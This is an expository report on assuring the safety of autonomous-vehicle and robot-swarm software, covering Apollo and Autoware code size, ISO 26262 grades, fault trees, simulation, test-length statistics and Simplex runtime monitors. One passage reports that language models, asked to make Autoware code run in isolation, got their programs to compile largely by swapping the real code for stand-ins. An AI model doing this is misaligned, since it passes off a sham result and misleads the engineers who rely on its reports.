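The best public evidence about the size of driving software comes from two open-source projects: Apollo, led by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, maintained by a foundation. In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) counted 185 relevant packages and 1,857 source files in Autoware. The packages have 786 interfaces for exchanging messages and requests. There are also 1,816 places where a setting can change how the software behaves, so two cars with the same code may act differently.

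Their analysis found 482 possible paths by which an input could influence a safety-related output, such as an emergency stop. The method is approximate and can't prove that data ever take a given path. The analysis also found 2,274 checks on data, of which 1,789 test whether a value lies within a range and only 22 test whether a message is late or out of date. One timing check can protect many messages, so the low count doesn't mean that Autoware has too few. But range checks alone would not catch the late camera images in the crossing example, because an out-of-date distance can still be within the accepted range.

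In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Haque, Erfan and colleagues scanned 1,957 C or C++ files and 314 Python files from Apollo. Apollo had grown quickly in its early years, from 35,000 to 220,000 lines of code according to 42how's *After 441 days of intensive learning* (2018), and to 400,000 after the release of version 3.5 according to the trade publication Just Auto. For comparison, *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found that 2,928 systems using machine learning averaged 34,000 lines each.

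Counts of learned models are rarer. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Peng and colleagues found 28 neural networks in Apollo. Some of these fed others, and ordinary code filtered their outputs. No comparable total seems to exist for recent versions, but *Moving Forward* (2024) names six models in the perception module of Apollo 9.0 alone. One processes camera images, one laser data, two find lanes, one locates traffic lights and one recognises their colour.

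These figures cover the whole driving system, so they don't show how much of it can affect pedestrians. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 modules, including documentation. At least 11 of them matter at a crossing, from planning and perception to device drivers and calibration tools. The study covers 1,331 bug fixes, each confined to a single file, so it can't show how often engineers have to change several components to repair one fault.

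Some evidence suggests that the code is also hard to separate for testing. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues asked two language models to write programs that would run 740 suspicious pieces of Autoware code individually. Of the programs that failed to compile at the first attempt, 80 per cent failed because a dependency was missing or wrongly connected. With repeated repairs, the better model got all its programs to compile, but largely by replacing the real code with a stand-in. This partly reflects the models' limits. Experienced Autoware developers would probably do better, but they would still have to supply the same message types, settings and neighbouring packages to run the code.

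Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who work with Apollo on real cars, warn in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* against blaming a single module for what a car does. They propose that researchers store each test run with the vehicle's condition, software version, settings and traffic scene. Without this information, a team that looks only at its own records may mistake a problem caused jointly by software and hardware for a fault in one module.

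### How integrity levels spread

Under ISO 26262, software gets its integrity level from the safety requirements it can violate. The crossing requirement would probably get the highest level, D, because it scores 10 points. A collision can kill (3), cars meet crossings very often (4), and neither the pedestrian nor a passenger can do much at the last moment (3). If a fault in the tracker could violate the requirement, the developers have to build the tracker to level D.

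The grade can also apply to software unrelated to pedestrians. If a component contains both grade D code and less critical code, all of it must meet grade D unless the developers show freedom from interference, meaning that no fault in the less critical code can spread and cause the grade D code to violate a safety requirement. A routine that only records data for later analysis can need to meet grade D because it could overwrite the tracker's memory.

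At a hypothetical rate of ten lines an hour, specifying, reviewing and testing 2 million lines of code to grade D would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 years of one person's time. Some of the code would be difficult to bring up to the standard however much time was available. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) cites an assessment of Apollo by Tabani and colleagues that found significant departures from the ISO 26262 software guidelines. The gaps were largest in modules that rely on libraries for running neural networks. The developers of these libraries had not designed them for safety-critical use.

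Some hazards would remain even with perfect compliance. Bagschik and colleagues describe an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway. Their analysis found that unclear responsibilities could lead workers to switch on the unmanned mode in a forbidden situation, even if every component worked correctly. Treating the software as grade D would have made it more reliable without removing this hazard. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise when the intended function is inadequate.

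### Sharing a requirement between two elements

To reduce the work, Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows two independent elements to share a requirement, each with a lower grade. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two new grades add up to the original one.

| Original grade | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
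| A | A and QM |

Each of the two elements must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. They must also be independent, so that a fault can't spread from one to the other and no single cause can disable both. Developers still have to integrate the two elements to the original grade, and the limits on random hardware failures don't change.

Suppose a camera system and a laser system can each order the car to brake for a pedestrian, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if a tenth of each system's misses come from fog that makes both miss the same pedestrian, both fail about once in 10,000. Adding the second system then reduces misses by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. Fog is an obvious common cause, but the two systems may also fail together because they share a clock, a map, a power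 supply or the people who labelled their training data.

Sharing a requirement also affects other requirements. If either system can stop the car, a false alarm from either causes unnecessary braking, which is hazardous because the car behind may not stop in time. Each system can violate the requirement against unnecessary braking on its own, so each takes that requirement's full grade. Designers could let the car brake only when both systems agree, but then neither system could protect a pedestrian by itself, and they could no longer share the crossing requirement in this way.

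Elements can't share a requirement when emergent behaviour means that none of them can meet it alone. For instance, two halves of a robot swarm can't share the limit on stationary robots, because neither half can keep the whole swarm within that limit. The elements also can't be shown to be independent if the danger comes from how they affect each other. Two planners that each choose safe paths could steer a car back and forth if control keeps switching between them.

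Components can still share an emergent requirement, however. A simple system that keeps the car stationary may prevent a collision at a crossing, however complicated the planner is. This is the idea behind pairing D with QM, which assigns the whole requirement to a small monitor and gives the complex software no safety grade. It works only if the monitor can detect the danger and stop the car in time.

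### Functions that conflict

In feature interaction, functions that each work correctly produce a bad result together. Suppose a car has a pedestrian function that sends a brake command every 100 ms and a cruise function that sends a speed command every 20 ms. The car follows whichever command came last, so the cruise function cancels each brake command within 20 ms. The hydraulics need 200 ms to reach full pressure, so the car hardly slows down.

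Designers can prevent this by giving the pedestrian function priority. But a car with many functions needs many such rules, and a rule that settles one conflict may create another. If braking for pedestrians always takes priority over steering round obstacles, the car may brake in a straight line towards a person it could have steered past.

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) searched for conflicts of this kind in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. The system had four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. A separate component decided which function's command the car would follow. Their program created traffic scenes, ran them in a simulator and built new scenes from those that came closest to a failure.

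Ordinary search methods reward scenes that run untested code or bring the car closer to an accident. The researchers combined both aims with a third, which rewarded scenes where the deciding component overruled a function and this made the car less safe. The combined search found more than twice as many interaction failures as either ordinary method. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that the failures were real faults, and that analysing the functions and their requirements had not revealed them.

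This is good evidence that conflicts can remain after careful analysis of each function, even when there are only four. It gives no estimate of how often they would cause harm on the road, because the program searched specifically for dangerous scenes. It also shows that engineers can find at least some of these failures before a car goes on sale if they test the functions together.

### When one change affects every learned model

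*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes a related problem in learned systems. A model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so if one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. The paper, by engineers at Google, sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It draws on the engineers' experience and reports no experiment that measures the effect.

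Suppose a model estimates the distance to a pedestrian by averaging a camera reading and a radar reading. The camera's readings are 1 m too short and the radar's are 1 m too long, so the average is right. The camera team then corrects the camera's error. The camera now passes a stricter test, but the average is half a metre too long and the car brakes later. Developers can retrain the model to rely more on the camera, which reduces the radar's influence even though the radar itself hasn't changed.

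Repairs to one component can also affect later ones. *Moving Forward* describes the traffic-light software in Apollo 9.0, which first proposes a region of the image, then uses one model to locate the light and another to recognise its colour. If developers improve the locating model so that it crops the image more tightly, the colour model receives images unlike those it was trained on. The colour model may then do better or worse, and testing the locating model alone won't show which.

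Conventional software can have this problem too, since programmers sometimes write code that compensates for a known error elsewhere. But that compensation is usually visible in the code, for example as a line that subtracts 1 m, whereas a learned model can acquire it from the data without anyone noticing. This makes it much harder to decide how much of the system a team must retest after a change.

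### Why partitioning helps only in part

A serious objection is that partitioning makes these numbers irrelevant, because it prevents most of the software from affecting the crossing requirement. *Painting the Landscape of Automotive Software in GitHub* (Kochanthara, 2022) puts the software in a high-end production car at more than 100 million lines. Most of it has nothing to do with pedestrians. If engineers can show that the music player can't disturb the planner, they don't have to develop the music player to grade D.

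Partitioning is a mature technique in aviation. According to Rushby, functions such as the autopilot and the flight management system traditionally had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data but couldn't stop the other system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so partitioning has to restore that separation. A small operating system core keeps programs from writing into each other's memory or taking more than their share of processor time. On the network, devices limit when and how often each component can transmit, so a faulty component can't block the others by transmitting constantly.

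Partitioning also makes a system easier to change. Rushby notes that engineers can add a component and know that the existing components keep their properties. This guarantee depends on the configuration, which must also be checked. The configuration specifies what may communicate with what, and in an aircraft it can take up many megabytes.

However, partitioning removes only unintended connections. In the crossing example, a guaranteed time slot for the planner could eliminate the scheduling error and recover 0.3 m of the margin, but the other errors would still use 3.2 m, more than the 3 m available. Those errors reach the brakes through connections that the designers intended. The planner needs the tracker's output, so blocking all the tracker's messages to keep out its errors would leave the car unable to perceive its surroundings.

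In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an intended connection carried a wrong signal. As Hugues and Cancila recount, a relief valve stayed open after receiving the command to close. The control room display showed the command instead of the valve's position, and the operators made wrong decisions based on it. Partitioning would have protected the connection to the display, but the operators would still have received the same misleading information.

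### What lines of code can measure

Another objection is that the number of lines is a poor measure of risk. A thousand lines that draw a menu are less dangerous than one wrong line in the brake controller. Defects are also spread unevenly. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned Apollo, Autoware and the simulator AirSim for security weaknesses and found them concentrated in modules related to perception. One type, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, made up 59.6 per cent of the total.

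The study by Camara and colleagues supports both sides. They examined 178 public collections of code for perception models, with a median of 14,000 lines. Larger collections had more errors, and the five without errors averaged only about 5,000 lines. But code that was easier to maintain tended to have fewer errors per thousand lines. The correlation was moderate (−0.397), and the maintainability score depends partly on code length. The collections are also research code, and only 7.3 per cent of them met the researchers' basic criteria for practical use, so the error rates may not apply to software in cars on the road.

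Line counts are especially misleading for learned models. A program can load a model with a single line of code, but the model's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that line counts leave out. Replacing the model file can change how a car responds to pedestrians without changing any code.

Given this objection, we can't estimate risk directly from the size of the software, and the invented figure of 200 defects would be worthless as an estimate for a real car. But size is still a reasonable guide to how much work checking the software takes, because reviewers have to read code before they can decide that it is harmless. For the crossing requirement, it would be more useful to know how many components can change when the car brakes, and by how much. The 482 paths in Autoware are a rough start on counting those components, but they don't include the size of each effect.

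## What can be predicted about the safety of the whole system

Even when engineers can't prove that a system will meet a safety requirement, they may be able to predict how often the system will violate it. They can calculate this from the failure rates of the components, simulate the system, or run the real one and count the violations.

### Calculating from component failure rates

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a dangerous event and works down through its causes to failures of single components. It joins causes with AND if all of them must occur and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose a car loses its brakes if its controller fails or if both of its hydraulic circuits fail. On a given trip, the controller has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing and each circuit has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the circuits fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1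 in 1,000,000. The chance that the car loses its brakes is then about 2 in 1,000,000.

As with the camera and laser systems in fog, the result depends heavily on the circuits failing independently. If 1 per cent of each circuit's failures come from a leak in a shared fluid reservoir, the car loses its brakes six times as often.

Engineers can make it plausible that hardware components will fail independently by giving them separate housings and power supplies. Two copies of a program, however, contain the same mistakes, so some designers have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote on each output. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculate the failure rate for three versions that run once a second and are each wrong once in a million runs. The system fails when at least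 two versions are wrong about the same input. That happens about once in 93 million hours if their errors are independent, but if nobody knows how the errors are related, the rate could be anything from zero to about once in 93 hours.

The paper describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but according to Butler and Finelli they can't establish it for very reliable ones. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still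 have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

A fault tree also needs a known link between component failures and the failure of the system. The brake's design provides that link. In the pedestrian crossing example, all ten parts stayed within their tolerances, so a fault tree would have no component failures to start from. Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, found similar limits when they compared four methods on a hypothetical drone swarm. The method based on failure modes covered incidents in single components but left out how components interact, and the method that used event trees (diagrams of what can follow from an initial event) suited only simple chains of events. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, consider accurate reliability analysis tractable only if the system is designed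 so that each model has to include few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways.

### Broken robots in a swarm

A swarm seems a good candidate for this kind of calculation because it has many identical robots and can lose some of them. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013) tested the idea on ten small wheeled robots that move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot avoids its neighbours and turns towards the centre of the swarm if it hasn't had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly more distance than those whose view of it is blocked by other robots, which makes the group drift towards it. A single robot can't find the beacon because its sensor detects whether the beacon is visible but not its direction. In the trials, the swarm needed at least five working robots.

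The swarm is therefore a k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least k of its n parts do. If robots fail independently and r is the probability that a robot still works at time t, the reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of n, and r = e^(−t/M), where M is a robot's mean time before failure. Bjerknes and Winfield set M to 8 hours, a value from earlier records of 13 robots of other makes. With n = 10 and k = 5, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5 per cent after 100 minutes, 84 per cent after 4 hours and 29 per cent after 8 hours. If a single working robot were enough (k = 1), the reliability after 8 hours would be 99 per cent. The prediction depends greatly on k, which the researchers could find only by running the swarm.

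The formula also treats every broken robot as absent. To find out what broken robots do, the researchers disabled some during trials and measured how long the others took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to leave the same spot) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
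| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, in the six runs in which the swarm reached the beacon |

A dead robot is an obstacle, and the delay it caused was small compared with the variation between runs. A robot whose motors have failed still sends its infrared signal, so its neighbours treat it as a member of the swarm and stay close, which anchors the swarm. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten. A reliability engineer who looked only at single robots would probably rate the dead one as worse, because it has lost more functions.

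Bjerknes and Winfield then extended the model to larger swarms. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to leave an anchor behind grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. They assumed that the swarm survives if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during that time. The paper gives a reliability of about 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40. The other rows are calculated from the same formula.

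| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 10 | Below 0.001 |

With the shorter time measured for a dead robot, the formula would give a reliability of 0.94 for a swarm of 40. If the robots were more reliable, with M rising from 8 to 24 hours, the swarm could have 70 robots instead of 20 before its reliability fell to 0.9.

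The experiments used no more than ten robots. The figures for larger swarms are extrapolations, and the limit of one tenth is a cautious guess from the small swarm, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The study is still a good counterexample to the common belief that adding robots automatically makes a swarm more reliable. The calculation worked only after experiments on the whole swarm had shown how many robots it needs and how much harm a broken one does.

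### Searching for hazards in a simulation

Simulation is the natural way to study weakly emergent behaviour because it is cheaper and safer than running fifty real drones. In a multi-agent simulation, each vehicle or robot has its own program and responds to the others.

Researchers at the University of York used such simulations to look for hazards in groups of military units and in air traffic. If a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank, for example, the consequences depend on which other units are nearby, what orders they have and when the mistake occurs. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) explored how to extract the causes of accidents from many simulated runs. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe the complete method in *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems*.

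Engineers first decide which accidents concern them, such as collisions between aircraft. They also list deviations, which are ways a unit could depart from its expected behaviour, such as losing its radio. To find these systematically, they apply five guide words to each of six parts of a general model of an agent. They then run the simulation with different combinations of deviations, including none, because a group can have an accident even when every member behaves normally.

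Twenty possible deviations give about a million combinations, usually too many to run. The York method assigns a probability to each deviation and skips any combination whose joint probability is below a cut-off, which the researchers took from the nuclear industry and set at 1 in 10 million per year, or about 1 in 100 billion per hour. Suppose each of the 20 deviations has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the cut-off for a run is 1 in 100 billion. A combination of three deviations then has a probability of 1 in a billion and is run, while a combination of four falls below the cut-off and is skipped. This leaves only 1,351 combinations. But the method, like the fault tree, relies on the deviations being independent. A thunderstorm that disrupts four units at once could make a skipped combination far more likely than calculated.

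Each run produces a long record of events. A learning program compares the runs and extracts rules, for instance that aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 when aircraft 1 has lost its radio. Another program traces an accident back through the record from each event to its causes. In one example, a drone detects an enemy unit, adopts the goal of destroying it, selects an air strike as its plan and drops a bomb. Engineers judge whether the chain is realistic. If it is, they change the design or the operating rules.

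Alexander and colleagues tried the method on two case studies, one invented and one from industry, and found some hazards they considered interesting. They present it as a way to find hazards rather than to confirm that a system is safe. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for this, because it may reveal a real hazard that engineers had missed even if several others turn out to be impossible in reality. To support a claim of safety, the simulation would have to include every serious hazard, and the search would have to find them all.

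### What a simulation can miss

The first difficulty is fidelity, or how closely a simulation matches the real system. In the cloakroom trials, robots spent four times as long together in the amber zone near the fire exit as the detailed simulator predicted. Small errors in how robots move or sense each other can have large effects on the group, and tests of single robots may not reveal them.

Developers can simulate a place in great detail. In *Testing for emergent behaviours in complex systems*, Moylan describes a digital model of a 32 km loop of roads in Oxfordshire, with working traffic lights and simulated errors in satellite positioning. Moylan works for a company that sells simulators and is more optimistic about the model than its small area justifies. Good results on the loop would be weak evidence of safety on a road with tram lines if the loop has none.

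Rare events are hard to study even in an accurate simulation. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million hours, a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time will take more than a year, on average, to produce it. Engineers can make unusual events more frequent and correct the result afterwards. For example, if simulated pedestrians step into the road 100 times as often as real ones, engineers count each resulting collision as a hundredth of a collision. But they need to know how often real pedestrians step into the road, and they have to guess in advance which rare events matter.

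A simulation can also produce a dangerous outcome without anyone noticing. If engineers program it to report only collisions, it won't report that two robots have blocked an exit, even if this happens in every run. Someone who looks through the record later may find the blockage, but only if they think to check the exits. Assumptions about the surroundings can hide hazards in the same way. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) proposes using simulation to find accidents that flawed assumptions of this kind could cause, but the approach is still a proof of concept.

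Alexander and colleagues warn that a detailed simulation with attractive animation may give engineers a false sense of security. They also worry that a convincing explanation from the tracing program could lead engineers to overlook other causes of the same accident. They think confidence that a search has found all serious hazards must rest on a theory of when a search is complete, because nobody can observe that no hazards remain.

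### Steering between the test cases

Mathematical proof can sometimes cover conditions that simulation has to sample one by one. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (September 2026) trained four small end-to-end models to steer a simulated car at 20 mph, two on a highway and two on an urban main road. For each road, they trained one model only on clear conditions and the other on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

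At regular points along each road they took two images from the same position, for instance one clear and one foggy. They then considered every possible blend of the two, from 0 per cent fog to 100 per cent. A test at both ends can miss a problem in the middle. Suppose a tiny model turns fog strength s into a steering change of

max(0, 2s − 1) − s

The change is 0 without fog and 0 in full fog, but −0.5 when s = 0.5.

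The researchers used a method called bound propagation, which takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain the output. For the tiny model, the simplest form of the method puts both terms between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct but much too wide. If engineers divide the fog strengths into 16 equal intervals and repeat the calculation for each, the lower limit rises to about −0.56, close to the true −0.5. Ghalan and colleagues also used 16 intervals, with a more precise version of the method.

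They next had to decide how much steering error is dangerous. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.16 m, which leaves 67 cm on each side. A steering error of angle δ (in radians) that lasts for T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by approximately

y = v²T²δ / (2L)

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the 67 cm margin. A model passes if fog, night or low sun can't change its steering by more than this on average along the road. The test uses the average because a brief error to the left followed by one to the right largely cancels out.

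The researchers compared the verdicts with simulated drives of three laps each. The two methods agreed in 10 of the 12 cases, excluding the clear conditions, where there is no disturbance to calculate. They agreed in all six highway cases, but the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives. The main road is the fairer test because the researchers reused this value there, and the methods agreed in four of the six cases.

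On the main road, the model trained only in clear conditions had an average error of 69 per cent of the tolerance in full fog, but 101 per cent at a fog strength of 0.41. With low sun, the error was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at a strength of 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed this model, even though it left its lane on every attempted lap. The paper presents this as evidence of failures hidden between the test cases. However, those laps took place at full strength, where the calculated errors were within the tolerance, so the larger errors at intermediate strengths don't explain why the car left its lane. The researchers have yet to drive the car at intermediate strengths.

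Both disagreements concern the mixed-trained model, which drove the main road successfully in fog and at night but failed the calculation. The calculation lets the strength of the fog or darkness vary freely from point to point along the road, and some patterns push the steering too far. No simulated drive contained such a pattern, because the simulator applies one strength to the whole road. Fog on a real road is often patchy, so these cases may be worth testing, although the worst pattern could be very unlikely.

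What the method guarantees is a limit on the average change in steering, at the recorded positions and for blends of the recorded images. It doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. That further step assumes that:

- half-strength fog looks like an even blend of a clear and a foggy image;
- the recorded positions represent what the camera sees once the car has begun to drift;
- steering errors last no longer than 1.85 seconds;
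- the model steers well enough in clear conditions.

The last assumption matters because the calculation measures only the change from clear conditions. With low sun, the mixed-trained model passed, yet in the simulated drive the car used all 67 cm of its room. The models are also tiny compared with current driving systems, with at most about 102,000 units, and they control only steering. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

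Within those limits, the method covers far more cases than a test campaign could. Testing just ten disturbance strengths at each of the 133 positions on the main road would mean driving 10¹³³ combinations, while the calculation covers the whole range in a few minutes. This is useful evidence about how one component responds to one kind of disturbance. It does not cover how the car interacts with other traffic, because the calculation includes no other road users.

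### How long a test has to be

Testing the real system avoids most problems of fidelity, but it takes a long time to show that failures are rare. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it survives n hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

This probability is 5 per cent when λn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a test without failures would be less than 5 per cent. Engineers therefore say that n failure-free hours support a rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

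A system must run for 30 million hours without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than once in 10 million hours. For one vehicle, that is about 3,400 years of continuous driving. A thousand vehicles could do it in 3.4 years if they all ran the same software day and night in representative conditions. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 47 million hours. It rises to 63 million hours with two failures and 105 million with five.

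The aviation limit that Harper discusses, 10⁻⁹ per hour for a dangerous failure, is a hundred times stricter. Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.1 million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once. They therefore rule out life-testing, which means running copies until they fail, for such systems.

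They found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A shutdown system that almost never has to act might qualify. A driving system doesn't, because it processes many images a second and each decision affects the next input.

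Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise observed that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that targets of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the 1993 paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest integrity level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

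After n hours without a failure, a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour needs other support, such as a proof or a simple design. Very reliable systems are still possible, since software can be much better than any test has shown.

### What a fleet's mileage can support

Driverless cars do not need to be as reliable as aircraft systems to match human drivers, who are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule above, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no higher.

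Some estimates are much larger. Moylan repeats an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that driverless cars would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock published this estimate in 2016, but it is for the more demanding task of measuring the death rate to within about 20 per cent. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 8.8 billion miles would bring about 96 deaths, which is enough for that precision. Ghalan and colleagues cite 6.62 billion km as the distance needed to show an improvement over motorway traffic that has one fatal accident per 662 million km. That is ten times the average distance between accidents, or roughly what the rule requires if the test fleet has five fatal accidents during the test.

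To see what a shorter record can establish, suppose a fleet of autonomous cars has driven 100 million miles with 50 injury crashes and no deaths, and that human drivers on the same roads would have had 200 injury crashes and one death.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Fleet | What the record supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 200 | 50 | A rate below about a third of the human one |
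| Deaths | 1 | 0 | A rate below three times the human one |

The result for injury crashes would be strong evidence, but the result for deaths would be very weak evidence because human drivers would also have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet with a quarter of the injury crashes would not necessarily cause about a quarter of the deaths, because its ratio of deaths to injuries could be quite different from that of human drivers. Fatal crashes by human drivers often involve alcohol or high speed, whereas a driverless car's worst crashes may come from a rare situation that its software misjudges.

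The comparison also has to be fair. If the fleet stays off the roads in snow, human crashes in snow don't belong in the comparison. If the company reports every scratch while human drivers report only serious damage, the fleet looks worse than it is. Remote staff who help cars in difficulty are part of the system, so the fleet's safety record doesn't apply to cars that operate without them.

Better statistics from a small system can't rule out emergent behaviour that appears only when the system grows. A thousand driverless cars in a large city mostly meet human drivers. If the fleet grows to 100,000, the cars often meet each other, and new effects may appear, such as braking that gets stronger from car to car down a line. The small fleet's record gives its failure rate only in the earlier traffic. Engineers can reduce the risk by expanding the fleet gradually and checking whether the failure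 rate changes, but each step takes time to produce enough data.

### After a software change

Statistical evidence applies to the system that produced it. Suppose a fleet has driven 30 million hours without a certain failure and then receives a software update. If the update affects only the music player, and partitioning isolates it from the driving software, the 30 million hours still count as evidence. If the update contains a retrained end-to-end driving model, any of the model's responses may have changed, and on a strict reading the count restarts at zero. The same can happen when requirements concern emergent behaviour, because a robot whose own program is unchanged may behave differently after an update changes its neighbours.

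Developers usually change software to improve it, so discarding all the evidence from earlier versions seems wasteful. Reliability growth models are an attempt to use the history of repairs instead. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one by one. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. In the fitted model, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

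If this trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the flight target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. But the remaining faults appear ever more rarely, and the model predicts that testers would need 340,000 years to find the 23rd. For five other programs, the predicted time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The trend also depends on repairs not introducing new faults, which is hard to guarantee in a system where one change can affect many components.

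Conservative Bayesian methods are a more careful way to reuse evidence. Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief and update it with new observations. In the conservative versions, engineers state only the beliefs they can justify and assume the least favourable case for everything else. Suppose engineers want to show that the updated software's failure rate is below b, one failure in 10 million hours. From earlier evidence, they believe with probability θ that the rate is no higher than a stricter limit, a.

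In the least favourable case, the good possibility is only just as good as they believe, with a rate of exactly a. The bad possibility has a rate barely above b, because a worse system would soon reveal itself by failing. After n failure-free hours, the probability that the software meets the target is then at least

θe^(−an) / (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

To find θ, suppose the engineers are 95 per cent sure that the old version failed less than once in 100 million hours, and 95 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse. Each belief has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the probability that both are right is at least 90 per cent. With θ = 0.9, a = 10⁻⁸ and b = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence after 8.3 million failure-free hours, a little over a quarter of the 30 million that the simple rule requires for a new system.

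Most of the reduction in driving hours comes from the engineers' confidence in the update. If they are only 65 per cent sure that it made nothing worse, θ falls to 0.6 and they need 28 million hours, almost as many as without the old evidence. The old evidence must also support a lower failure rate than the target, b. If it supported only b, the good and bad possibilities would have almost the same failure rate, and the engineers could not tell them apart with any realistic amount of driving.

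The mathematics therefore can't replace an analysis of what the update affects. Engineers may be able to justify a figure of 95 per cent for a corrected time limit in one partitioned component by reviewing the change and repeating the relevant tests. They have much less evidence for a retrained driving model, because they can't inspect the change line by line, and tests that would reveal a slightly higher rate of rare failures would take about as long as the driving the engineers hope to avoid.

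## Runtime monitors that let a requirement rest on fewer components

When engineers can't verify a complex controller, they can add a simple, verified monitor that takes control away from it during operation, before it does harm. This approach is called runtime assurance. A safety requirement then depends mainly on the monitor and whatever takes over, which engineers may be able to specify, test and prove correct in the ordinary way. Pairing a grade D monitor with ungraded software under ISO 26262 relies on the same idea.

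### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the system's normal work. It can be an end-to-end model, and nobody has to explain how it chooses its commands.
- The backup controller is much simpler and only has to keep the system safe, for example by braking to a stop.
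- The monitor checks at short intervals whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the complex controller stayed in charge a little longer.
- The switch sends one controller's commands to the motors and brakes, as the monitor directs.

In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts its possible outcomes. If those outcomes are acceptable, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the backup takes over until the monitor's checks show that the complex controller can safely resume control.

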